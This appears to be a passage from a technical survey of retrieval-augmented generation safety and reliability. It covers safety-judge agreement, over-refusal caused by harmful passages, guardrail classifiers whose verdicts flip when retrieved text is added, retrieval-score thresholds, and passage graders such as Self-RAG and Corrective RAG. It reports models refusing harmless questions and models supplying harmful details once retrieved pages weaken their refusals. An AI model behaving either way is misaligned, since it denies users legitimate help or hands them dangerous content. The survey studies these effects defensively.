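Nawal and colleagues suggest that an on-topic page activates knowledge the model already has, because the harmful details in a reply were often missing from the page. When they hid the page's subject-specific words but kept its disapproving tone, the model went back to refusing. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the earlier conjecture, although pages with different attitudes also differed in length and source.

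### How far the safety judges agree

All these results depend on language models that label answers as safe or unsafe. An and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2 with a second judge and found 85% agreement. That sounds high, but two judges who call most answers safe will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each call 15% of answers unsafe at random, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of answers. An observed agreement of 85% therefore gives a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

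Indira Saravanan and Fraser used kappa to measure how well their three judges agreed. It was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. When they added the separate label for whether a reply conveyed the harmful information, agreement among all four was 0.56 on a similar scale.

Much of the disagreement between the judges depended on the subject. On fraud, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of replies, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard. This is probably because Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran ShieldGemma with four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content), none of which is about fraud. On chemical weapons, the order reversed and ShieldGemma flagged the most. Builders therefore need to check that a judge's categories cover their application's risks.

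In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the safety of replies to two groups of questions. The models agreed more closely on the first group, which covered violence and crime, than on the second, which covered advice in regulated fields and automated decisions about people. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The judges were applying different policies, so reading the replies more carefully would not resolve their disagreement. A pharmacy has to decide what its assistant may advise on before any judge can enforce that policy.

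Vishnubhotla and colleagues also show that raw agreement can be misleading. When they translated the same replies about advice and decisions into five other languages, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time. Its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, because it gave almost every reply the same verdict. Chance-corrected scores can look too low when one verdict dominates, so it is best to report both measures.

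An automated judge's average over many replies is more reliable than its verdict on a single reply. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three judges agreed with a fourth on 84.8% to 91.2% of 467 replies to harmful requests. But the estimated share of harmful requests that a protected model complied with ranged only from 1.96% to 2.82%, depending on the judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser likewise found that their main trends held under every judge. Automated judges are therefore better suited to comparing two systems than to deciding whether a particular customer should see an answer.

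An average can still be wrong if all the judges share an error, or if an error affects one condition more than another. A judge will rarely label a plain refusal as harmful, but it could mislabel a detailed, harmless summary. If retrieval turns refusals into summaries, some of the measured rise in unsafe answers could be due to this mislabeling.

### Harmful passages can block harmless questions

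Retrieved text can also cause the opposite error, a false refusal. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces a test set, RagRefuse, to measure this. RagRefuse covers six areas, including medicine, chemistry and law, and pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. For example, a question about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain comes with two ordinary medical passages and one about a forged medical certificate.

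Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. The Llama model seldom refused when all the passages were harmless, but it refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose. One harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the rate. The model refused most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

The 53.4% may include some reasonable refusals. The prompt limited the model to information in the passages, and in some test cases every passage was harmful. A model that declined because those passages did not answer the question was following its instructions. Maskey and colleagues sorted refusals by how directly the model expressed them and did not separate refusals due to missing evidence from those due to harmful content.

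Maskey and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. They averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, separately over harmless questions it answered and harmless questions it refused. Adding the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards answering. This cut Llama's refusals of harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. But they chose the settings using harmless questions from the test set, which may overstate the improvement. The method could also make the model answer more harmful requests, so anyone adopting it should measure how many it answers.

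False refusals are a practical risk for the pharmacy. A parent who asks about the signs of a paracetamol overdose needs an answer based on passages about poisoning, but those passages could lead a cautious model to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's false refusals and Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers may have the same cause. In both cases, whether the model refuses seems to depend on the whole prompt, so the passages can affect the response more than the request does.

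### What screening passages can prevent

Screening works well when a retrieved passage contains the harmful answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, replacing such a document with on-topic ones cut the share of replies conveying the harmful information from 41–91% to 4–19%, depending on the model. Screening can also prevent false refusals by removing harmful text retrieved for a harmless question. How much it helps depends on the collection. A perfect filter would have prevented so little in the Wikipedia test because only 5.3% of sets were unsafe.

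Real filters are also far from perfect. Nawal and colleagues ran the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on their web pages without showing it the request. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful request, so it missed most of the dangerous ones. It also flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed such a request, so it would have removed some of the warnings. A general safety filter is also unsuited to catching an outdated children's dose, because nothing in the wording is harmful.

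Filtering passages cannot stop a model from supplying harmful details from memory or using a harmless passage for a harmful purpose. Preventing that requires checking the request before the search and the answer before the user sees it. It also helps to choose a model that still refuses harmful requests when given passages, which a builder can find out only by testing it with passages. Training can also help. *SafeSearch* (2025) rewarded small search agents for safe search queries as well as for safe and useful answers. Harmful outputs fell by over 90% compared with an agent trained only to be useful, and the agents answered questions about as well.

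Retrieved passages also distort the verdicts of safety classifiers, which is a reason not to put the request, passages and answer through one combined check. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. On average, adding the passages reversed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, and 72% of those reversals went from right to wrong. It also reversed 8.4% of the verdicts on answers. The researchers checked a sample of 150 of these reversals by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong.

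A single passage was enough to cause many of the reversals in the classifiers' verdicts. On harmless requests, most reversals corrected a false alarm, so the passages seem to shift verdicts towards "safe" whatever the request. Telling the classifiers to ignore the passages reduced reversals in several cases, but for four of the five classifiers judging requests, a larger share of the remaining reversals were mistakes.

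The request check should therefore run on the request without the passages, and the answer check should run on the request and the answer. The passage check also needs the request, because whether a passage is dangerous often depends on what someone wants to do with it. When Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the request and the page together, it blocked 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. When they paired the same pages with a neutral request, it blocked only 35.0%. The classifier was reacting mainly to the request, so it would usually miss a harmful purpose behind an innocent question.

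The answer check can catch such a case because it examines the text the user would receive. It is also the only one of the three checks that can catch details from the model's memory. When Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to filter answers, 5.1% of the replies written with a web page were harmful and passed the filter, compared with 3.6% of those written without one. The filter also wrongly flagged between 21% and 25% of harmless replies. To avoid withholding that many good answers, a pharmacy would have to tune the filter on its own customers' questions or send flagged answers to a pharmacist for review.

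## Using retrieval scores to detect a failed search

The check that needs the least extra computation uses the similarity scores that the retriever has already computed. Usually, the software drops every passage that scores below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.8, and the system refuses to answer for lack of evidence if no passage is left. The search therefore counts as failed only if the highest score is below the cut-off. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports that the RAG toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex filter passages this way.

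Developers choose very different similarity thresholds. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined nine pieces of software that compare a cosine similarity with a fixed threshold, for example to spot duplicates, and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. No single threshold could suit them all, because a similarity score has no fixed meaning.

### Why the same score means different things

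Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to 0–1. With three encoders, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76, but with e5-base and gte-base the average was only about 0.2. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, but a cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of them with one encoder and 84.5% with another. All six encoders ranked the pairs in roughly the right order, so they differed mainly in scale.

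The difference in scale comes from training, which rewards gaps between scores whatever their level. Some developers also divide the scores by a small number called the temperature before computing the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the right passage's lead of 0.05 over another passage becomes a lead of 5, which makes it *e*⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other in the loss calculation. Spreading the scores further would barely reduce the loss, so they can all stay in a narrow band. Hugging Face's *bge base en*, the documentation for one such encoder, gives the band as roughly 0.6 to 1 and warns that a score above 0.5 does not mean that two texts are similar. In Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion thread about another encoder, a user reports a score of 0.82 for the word "here" and the random letters "ajkshdk".

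The same rule for choosing a cut-off gives a different number for each encoder. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) set the cut-off at the midpoint between the average score of matching texts and the average score of non-matching ones. For five encoders, this gave 0.25, 0.32, 0.46, 0.73 and 0.77.

Scores also vary with the subject matter, even with the same encoder. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, measured how similar the questions within several public test sets were to one another. The average similarity was 0.449 for questions from an English grammar forum and 0.289 for a set of factual claims to verify. Questions unrelated to grammar scored 0.276 against the grammar questions, which is close to the average similarity among the factual claims. A cut-off that suits a narrow collection could therefore reject most legitimate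 questions to a broad one.

How well a score cut-off works also depends on the kind of question. A question about the dosing guidance in force in 2010 closely matches a passage about the 2015 guidance, because only the year differs. Researchers can measure how much this harms a cut-off.

### Measuring a check with AUROC

The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful search has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one:

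$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{success}}>s_{\text{failure}})$$

The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the successful search has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Suppose two successful searches score 0.84 and 0.78, and two failed ones score 0.80 and 0.65. The success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.78 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that failures tend to score higher than successes.

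AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows a fair comparison between encoders whose scores have different scales. It doesn't show how many errors a check will make at its operating point, the threshold at which the check runs, so a builder has to measure the error count separately.

### The top score and the shape of the list

The scores below the top one carry information that a cut-off ignores. Here are two invented searches, each returning three passages:

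| | Search 1 | Search 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.82, 0.61, 0.58 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Top score | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| First minus second | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| First minus last | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.107 | 0.005 |

A cut-off treats the two searches alike, but in Search 1 one passage scores well above the rest, as a passage with the answer might. In Search 2, three passages score about equally, which often happens when they all share the question's topic and none answers it. Using the gap between scores also partly solves the problem of scale. If an encoder adds 0.3 to every score, the top score rises by 0.3 and the gap stays the same.

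A successful search can also produce nearly equal scores, for example when the collection contains three copies of the right leaflet. Holdcroft and colleagues reduce the risk of mistaking this for a failed search by subtracting the 25th score from the first, so that a handful of good passages at the top cannot close the gap. The system can compute 25 scores and still give the generator only five passages.

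Holdcroft and colleagues tested the top score, this gap and four related measures with 11 retrievers on 28 datasets. Four of the datasets contain ordinary questions, where matching the topic is usually enough. Twelve contain questions with a condition about time, and another twelve contain questions that require logical reasoning. A search counted as successful if at least one of its top 25 passages was relevant. The table shows the AUROC for five of the retrievers, first using the top score and then using the gap:

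| Retriever | Ordinary questions | Questions about time | Questions requiring logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.749 → 0.805 | 0.626 → 0.701 | 0.538 → 0.608 |
| E5 | 0.736 → 0.777 | 0.648 → 0.709 | 0.552 → 0.628 |
| Qwen | 0.698 → 0.787 | 0.536 → 0.661 | 0.571 → 0.653 |
| ReasonIR | 0.621 → 0.626 | 0.544 → 0.638 | 0.520 → 0.611 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.701 → 0.695 | 0.472 → 0.526 | 0.611 → 0.622 |

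The improvement was largest for the encoder Instructor-Large on ordinary questions, where AUROC rose from 0.583 to 0.724. On questions requiring logic, the top score was close to useless with every vector retriever. The gap did better, but its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.65. The gap made little difference for keyword search. Using some measure of shape, such as the gap or the standard deviation, mattered far more than which one was used.

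A modest AUROC gives users a modest benefit. In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B answered 1,384 of the logical questions from the top five passages, and GPT-4o marked the answers. When the system answered every question, 63.5% of its answers were correct on average across the retrievers. Accuracy was 65.8% when it answered only the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, and 74.1% when it answered only the tenth with the largest gaps. Using the gap this way, the system would refuse nine questions out of ten and still get about a quarter of the rest wrong. If it refused only half of the questions, accuracy would be 68.8% with the gap and 64.5% with the top score.

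### Training a classifier on the scores

A builder with labelled questions can combine many measures of the score list's shape instead of choosing one. In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) did this for the Czech nuclear regulator, which cannot send its documents to an outside language model. They trained a small classifier to predict from 24 features whether a search had succeeded. Fifteen features describe the shape of the list, such as how steeply the scores fall and how many exceed 0.8. Four describe the general similarity between the question and the collection, and five describe the question's wording, such as its length and whether it contains numbers.

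They tested the classifier on 14,514 questions about eight subjects, including physics, finance and pharmaceuticals, training it separately for each subject. A search counted as successful if at least one of its top ten pages could answer the question on its own. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.593 for the top retrieval score. It also beat a language model that read the retrieved pages and judged whether they were sufficient (0.649), and it took 2 milliseconds per question, compared with 6.3 seconds for the language model. Adding the language model's judgment as a 25th feature raised the AUROC to 0.863, a difference that could be due to chance.

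The regulator's own collection has 517 pages. Veselý and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,510 questions for it, including 500 on topics that the documents do not cover. The questions on uncovered topics produced flat lists of scores, and the classifier distinguished these questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.934. The top score alone had an AUROC of 0.489, slightly worse than chance.

The same tests show where scores stop being enough:

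- **Missed pages.** For questions that the documents could answer, the classifier separated successful searches from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.764. It was much better at noticing an absent topic than at noticing that the search had missed the right page.
- **New subjects.** When the classifier met a subject that was not in its training data, its average AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.706.
- **Remaining errors.** At a threshold of 0.5, it still let through 12% of the questions on topics that the regulator's documents do not cover.

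The regulator's questions were synthetic, and all the results come from a single retriever, so live performance could differ. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) supports the general approach for questions that need more than one search. It identifies three useful predictors of failure: the top passage's lead over the rest, the best score in the second search, and the length of the question.

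Faulty labels may also favour methods based on scores. Holdcroft and colleagues counted a search as failed when it returned none of the passages marked as relevant, and Veselý and colleagues used a similar rule. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested this kind of rule with four retrievers on a set of conversational questions. A language model read the passages from the supposedly failed searches and found the answer in 28% of those searches with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest, usually in a passage that nobody had marked. Under the faulty labels, a retrieval score looked like the best detector of insufficient passages, even though it involved no reading of the text. The classifier's lead over the language model may therefore be smaller than it appears. The test with Qwen3.6-27B is less exposed to this problem because it measured whether the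 answers were correct.

### Detecting questions outside the collection's subject

Some searches fail because the user asks about something the collection was not meant to cover. A system can often detect this from the question's vector alone, before it checks any retrieval scores.

Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built such a detector in four steps:

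1. Find the directions in which the collection's document vectors vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
2. Keep the directions that best separate example questions inside the subject from examples outside it. Fewer than 15 of the original 768 dimensions were usually enough.
3. Place the new question in this smaller space and look for example questions within a set distance.
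4. Follow the majority of those neighbours. If there are none, treat the question as outside the subject.

They also tried conventional classifiers in place of the last two steps. Across collections on Covid-19 vaccines, substance use and fourteen other subjects, the methods were between 81% and 99% accurate, and mostly above 90%. The outside questions in these tests came from other subjects, which makes them easy to recognise. On questions that users of the forum 4chan had sent to a vaccine chatbot to disrupt it, accuracy fell to between 51% and 77%.

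In a further test, one of the classifiers, trained on artificial attacks, correctly accepted 134 of 150 questions about vaccines but caught only 48 of 150 off-topic questions from 4chan. GPT-4o accepted 126 and caught 89. The examples of off-topic questions therefore need to resemble the ones users will send. The classifier was faster, taking 26 millionths of a second per question compared with 3.2 seconds for GPT-4o. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also stress that a question can be on topic and still be a harmful request, so this detector does not replace a safety check on the request.

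Routing by example questions is simpler to build. The builder lists valid and invalid questions, and the software compares each new question with both lists. Ferrazzi and colleagues tested such a router on equal numbers of valid and invalid questions. They measured F1, which combines the share of valid questions sent to the search with the share of searched questions that were valid. A system that runs a search for every question scores 66.7%, because it covers all the valid questions but half of its searches are for invalid ones. The router scored 95.7% on finance, 96.6% on English grammar and 87.9% on factual claims.

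A language model that decided whether to search did slightly better on finance (98.8%) and grammar (99.8%), but scored only 64.6% on factual claims. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low score to the category's lack of a clear boundary, since a factual claim can be about anything. Their invalid questions were also easy, because they had instructed GPT-4o to write plainly off-topic ones.

In the pharmacy example, either method would stop a question about car insurance but not the parent's question about paracetamol. These methods only detect questions outside the assistant's subject, and the paracetamol question is within it, even though the leaflet needed to answer it is missing.

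### Setting a threshold

A threshold copied from a tutorial or another product has no known error rate. A builder can set one with a known error rate as follows:

1. **Collect questions from the deployment.** Use what real users ask, including questions that the collection cannot answer. Run each search and read the passages to label it as a success or a failure. Existing relevance marks are a poor substitute, as Kochergin and Konovalov found, and so are small language models. The four small models they tried accepted between 7% and 31% of passage sets that came from a search for a different question.
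2. **Divide the questions into three groups.** Use one group to fit the calibration, another to choose the threshold and the last to test the result.
3. **Fit a logistic calibration.** This converts the raw score into an estimated probability that the search succeeded.
4. **Choose the threshold.** The right choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a false refusal.
5. **Test it on the held-out questions.** Count the failed searches that pass and the successful ones that the system would refuse.
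6. **Repeat the procedure when the encoder or the collection changes.**

Logistic calibration fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled searches. For a score *s*, which can be the top score or the gap, the estimated probability of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Fitting finds the slope *a* and the offset *b* that best match the labels. Suppose *s* is the gap between the first and second scores, and fitting gives *a* = 15 and *b* = −1.5. Search 1 in the earlier example has a gap of 0.21, so *as + b* is 1.65 and *p* is about 0.84. Search 2 has a gap of 0.01, so *as + b* is −1.35 and *p* is about 0.21. A threshold of *p* = 0.5 corresponds to a gap of 0.10.

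When *a* is positive, the curve always rises, so calibrating a single score leaves the order of the searches and the AUROC unchanged. Calibration can't help a score that fails to separate successes from failures, but it gives the threshold a meaning that stays the same when the scale of the scores changes. Tacheny fitted a separate curve to human similarity ratings for each of six encoders. With raw scores, between 29% and 73% of the pairs accepted at a cut-off of 0.8 were truly similar, depending on the encoder. After calibration, the figure was between 80% and 85% for all six. The calibrated scores no longer matched the human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, so a calibration holds only for the kind of judgment used to fit it.

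In *BeliefRAG*, Pu (2026) tested how well a calibration carries over to new questions. The system combines seven signals, including retrieval scores and a language model's rating of how well the passages support an answer, to estimate whether the generator will answer correctly. Pu fitted the logistic curve on 300 questions from one dataset, chose the settings on another 156, and then applied it unchanged to six datasets. Calibration reduced the largest difference between the datasets' median scores from 0.352 to 0.048, so a single threshold fell at a similar point in each set of scores.

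Similar medians do not prove that the probabilities are accurate. The system's answers scored 0.766 on its best dataset and 0.410 on its worst, and accurate probabilities would probably reflect some of that difference. In a second experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.651 when the evidence came from web snippets instead of Wikipedia. The signals had become worse at ranking good evidence above bad, which moving the threshold cannot fix. A change in the collection therefore calls for new labelled questions and a new test, even if the encoder stays the same.

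The number of labelled questions needed depends on the method. A few hundred can be enough to fit a curve with two parameters, while Veselý and colleagues trained their 24-feature classifier on 1,032 to 1,747 questions per subject.

### High scores without an answer

Even a well-calibrated score measures how closely a passage matches the question, and a close match may lack the answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, studied this problem with tables because they could alter a table slightly so that it no longer answered a question. In one example, the question is which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer scores 0.88, but a table covering other periods scores 0.89, apparently because it contains the value "14 days".

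The test has 209 questions and 637 tables. The best vector retriever put a table from the right group of near-identical ones first for 67.0% of questions, but it put the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. Within the right group, it did about as well as picking at random. Deleting details that a question did not need made a row harder to find, even though the row still contained the answer. The scores seem to depend more on how much content matches than on whether the particular fact is present. A model that read the question together with each candidate table put the right one first for 57.4% of questions.

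The pharmacy faces the same problem. The following invented scores compare its search for the children's paracetamol dose with the search it would have made if someone had added the current leaflet:

| | Leaflet missing | Leaflet present |
|---|---|---|
| Top five scores | 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81, 0.74 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81 |
| Top score | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| First minus fifth | 0.12 | 0.07 |

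Without the leaflet, the withdrawn guidance (passage C) ranks first and the unsigned upload (passage D) second. Every score but the last is above 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.8 would remove only the storage instructions. A cut-off of 0.87 would happen to separate the two searches, but it would also refuse any successful search whose best passage scored 0.86. The gap between the top and bottom scores is misleading because it is larger without the leaflet, which otherwise pushes the storage instructions out of the top five. A low score can justify an early refusal, but after a high score the system still has to read the passages.

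## Grading passages one at a time and removing the irrelevant ones

A grader reads the question and a passage together and decides whether the passage contains information needed for the answer. It can catch a single detail that makes a passage useless, which comparing vectors can miss. Grading takes more computation than comparing vectors, so systems grade only the passages that the search returned.

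### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | Input | Output | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | Question and passage | A relevance score | One run of a small model per passage | Treats matching names or wording as an answer |
| Entailment model | Passage, question and a proposed answer | Entailed, contradicted or neither | Writing the proposed answer, then one run of a small model | Rejects useful passages |
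| Prompted language model | Instructions, question and passage | Yes or no, or a grade | One run of a large model per passage | Accepts passages that only share the topic |
| Classifier trained on expert labels | Question and passage | Yes or no | Experts' time, then one run per passage | Unreliable on subjects missing from its training data |

**Cross-encoders.** Most rerankers are cross-encoders whose scores are used only to sort the passages. Adding a cut-off turns a reranker into a filter. Without one, a reranker can promote the most distracting passages when the collection holds no answer. Builders can set the cut-off with the calibration procedure used for retrieval scores. Cross-encoders are fast. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) retrieved 100 passages per question and found that a cross-encoder reranked them in about 0.2 seconds, compared with about 20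 seconds for GPT-4o.

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, used one with 407 million parameters as a filter. Their system writes two answers, one with the retrieved passage and one without it. It keeps the first only if the entailment model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the passage implies that answer. For example, a search for who plays Jason on *General Hospital* returns a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper Barrett. The passage doesn't imply an answer to the question, so the system should use the answer it wrote without the passage.

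Without the filter, retrieval raised accuracy on three of five question sets and lowered it on the other two. With the filter, retrieval did not lower accuracy on any set, but the gains shrank because the filter also discarded relevant passages. A pharmacy would have to make the model refuse, rather than answer from memory, when the filter rejects every passage, because a refusal is safer than a dose from the model's memory. An entailment model also can't detect outdated guidance, because an outdated passage does support the outdated dose it gives.

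**Prompted language models** need no training, but they tend to grade too generously. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that models consistently overrated passages that did not meet the need behind a question, often with high confidence. Passage length and surface wording could also sway the scores. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites an experiment that misled a model into rating an irrelevant document "perfectly relevant". As with the safety judges, averages are more dependable than single grades. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison in which grades from models ranked whole search systems much as reference grades did, but agreed less on individual topics. A filter depends on grades for individual passages, so ranking search systems well doesn't show that a model will filter well.

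**Classifiers trained on expert labels.** Kim and colleagues had already collected expert judgments on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages, and they used these to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer yes or no. They measured the filter with F1, calculated from precision *P* (the share of kept passages that are relevant) and recall *R* (the share of relevant passages that the filter keeps):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

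The trained filter had an F1 of 0.623, compared with 0.521 for the same model without the training and 0.442 for GPT-4o. Keeping every passage would give an F1 of about 0.36 (precision 0.218, recall 1), so GPT-4o's filtering was only modestly better than no filtering. Even the trained filter makes many mistakes. If its precision and recall were equal, it would discard about 38% of the relevant passages, and about 38% of the passages it kept would be irrelevant.

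*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) also favours trained classifiers, but each one needs labels for its own topic. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tries to avoid both the labelling and the repeated model calls by using a language model to turn general grading guidelines into programs that label the documents.

### A usable grading question

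Asking a model "Is this passage relevant to the question?" invites it to accept anything on the same topic. A more useful prompt asks for needed information and for proof that the passage contains it:

> Using only the passage below, decide whether it states at least one fact needed to answer the question. A fact counts if it gives all or part of the answer, identifies someone or something that the answer depends on, or states a condition or warning that could change the answer. Sharing the question's topic is not enough. If the passage states such a fact, reply YES and copy the exact words. Otherwise reply NO.

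Accepting part of an answer follows the rule that Kim and colleagues gave their experts. The clause about warnings is meant to keep passages such as one explaining that many cold remedies contain paracetamol. That passage gives no dose, but a parent needs it to avoid giving the drug twice. Copying the exact words lets ordinary software confirm that they occur in the passage, but not that they help answer the question, so the builder still needs to test the prompt on labelled passages. Small changes of wording can alter the verdicts considerably, according to *Topic-Specific Classifiers*.

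### Self-RAG: a generator that grades its own passages

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a single model to retrieve, write and grade. While writing, it also produces special markers that record its judgments. It builds an answer one sentence at a time:

1. **Decide whether to search.** The model predicts whether retrieved text would help with the next sentence.
2. **Grade and write.** For each retrieved passage separately, it marks the passage as relevant or irrelevant and writes a possible next sentence.
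3. **Check the sentence.** It marks whether the passage fully supports, partly supports or does not support the sentence, and rates the sentence's usefulness from 1 to 5.
4. **Choose.** It ranks the possible sentences, keeps the best two and continues from them.

The ranking uses the probabilities of the most desirable markers. With the default weights, a sentence's score is

$$p(\text{sentence})+1.0\,s_{\text{relevant}}+1.0\,s_{\text{supported}}+0.5\,s_{\text{useful}}$$

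Each *s* is the probability of the best marker divided by the total probability of all markers of that kind. If "relevant" has a probability of 0.6 and "irrelevant" 0.2, then *s* for relevance is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. An irrelevant passage therefore gets a lower score but can still be chosen. A builder can instead exclude any sentence that receives an unwanted marker, such as "no support".

To train the generator, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 produce between 4,000 and 20,000 example judgments for each kind of marker. They trained a second model on these examples and used it to add markers to 150,000 training texts. The generator then learned from these texts to write the markers itself. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 54.9%. When they trained the same base model on the same texts without markers or passages, and gave it retrieved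 passages during the test, it scored 48.7%.

Self-RAG only works with a generator trained for it. When other researchers ran the procedure with an ordinary Llama 2 model, it scored 29.0% on PopQA, compared with 50.5% for plain RAG.

### Corrective RAG: a separate grader

Those researchers were Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their own method puts the grading in a separate model, so it works with any generator. The grader is a version of T5-large with 0.77 billion parameters, and the procedure is as follows:

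1. **Score the passages.** The grader gives each of about ten passages a score from −1 to 1.
2. **Label the search.** If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the label is "Correct". If every passage scores below a lower threshold, the label is "Incorrect". All other searches are "Ambiguous". For PopQA the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99.
3. **Refine or replace the text.** After "Correct", the system cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same grader, drops the weak ones and joins the rest. After "Incorrect", it discards the passages, searches the web and refines what it finds. After "Ambiguous", it combines the refined passages with refined web text.
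4. **Answer.** The generator writes its answer from the resulting text.

The label "Correct" only means that one passage looked relevant, so withdrawn guidance could receive it. The web search is also a poor fit for a pharmacy because it replaces a reviewed collection with pages that no pharmacist has approved. A pharmacy's system should instead refuse to answer for lack of evidence.

The grader judged the quality of PopQA searches correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. With Llama 2, Corrective RAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9%. Adding web results to plain RAG without grading gave 52.2%, so web search alone does not explain the gain. Cutting passages into strips mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 49.8%, slightly below plain RAG. Removing any one of the three labels lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Excluding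 the searches, the full method took about 0.51 seconds per question, compared with 0.36 for plain RAG.

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with free components and found a similar gain, from 51.4% to 54.4%. The plain version used only the top passage, so some of the gain may come from having more text.

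Yalavarthi also examined nine examples and found that the names in the question and passage had the most influence on the grader's score. The training labels are probably the reason. Yan and colleagues derived them from the title of the Wikipedia article about each question's subject, so a grader can do well on them by matching names. The grader gave a low score to a correct passage for "Who directed Titanic?", perhaps because film titles were rare in its training data. On a set of science questions, which seldom name a person, it labelled 88.3% of searches "Ambiguous", although Yalavarthi had not adjusted the thresholds for that set. It usually labelled searches for PopQA questions about religion "Correct", but only 5% of the answers were right.

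### What has improved on them by 2026

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents both methods as standard patterns, and newer systems mostly change one part of the design. Dai and colleagues describe several such changes. Some rerankers now compare many passages at once instead of scoring each alone. Small trained models remove unhelpful sentences, which extends the idea behind the strips. Reinforcement learning trains search agents to look for useful evidence and ignore the rest, so grading becomes part of the agent's behaviour.

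*ReFilter* (2026) filters retrieved text token by token. When its developers replaced 33% and then 66% of the retrieved text with irrelevant medical text from Wikipedia, ReFilter's performance fell less than that of the other methods they tested.

Liu and colleagues changed what the grader measures in their system, CoRM-RAG, which addresses questions that contain a mistaken belief. Someone who asks "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" will probably get passages that support the false claim, because those passages match the question best. An ordinary grader may accept them for the same reason.

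To train a better grader, Liu and colleagues rewrote each training question in five misleading or distracting ways, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" A language model then answered all five versions using the same passage, and the passage's score was the share of correct answers. They then trained a cross-encoder to predict this score, so a running system doesn't have to repeat the experiment.

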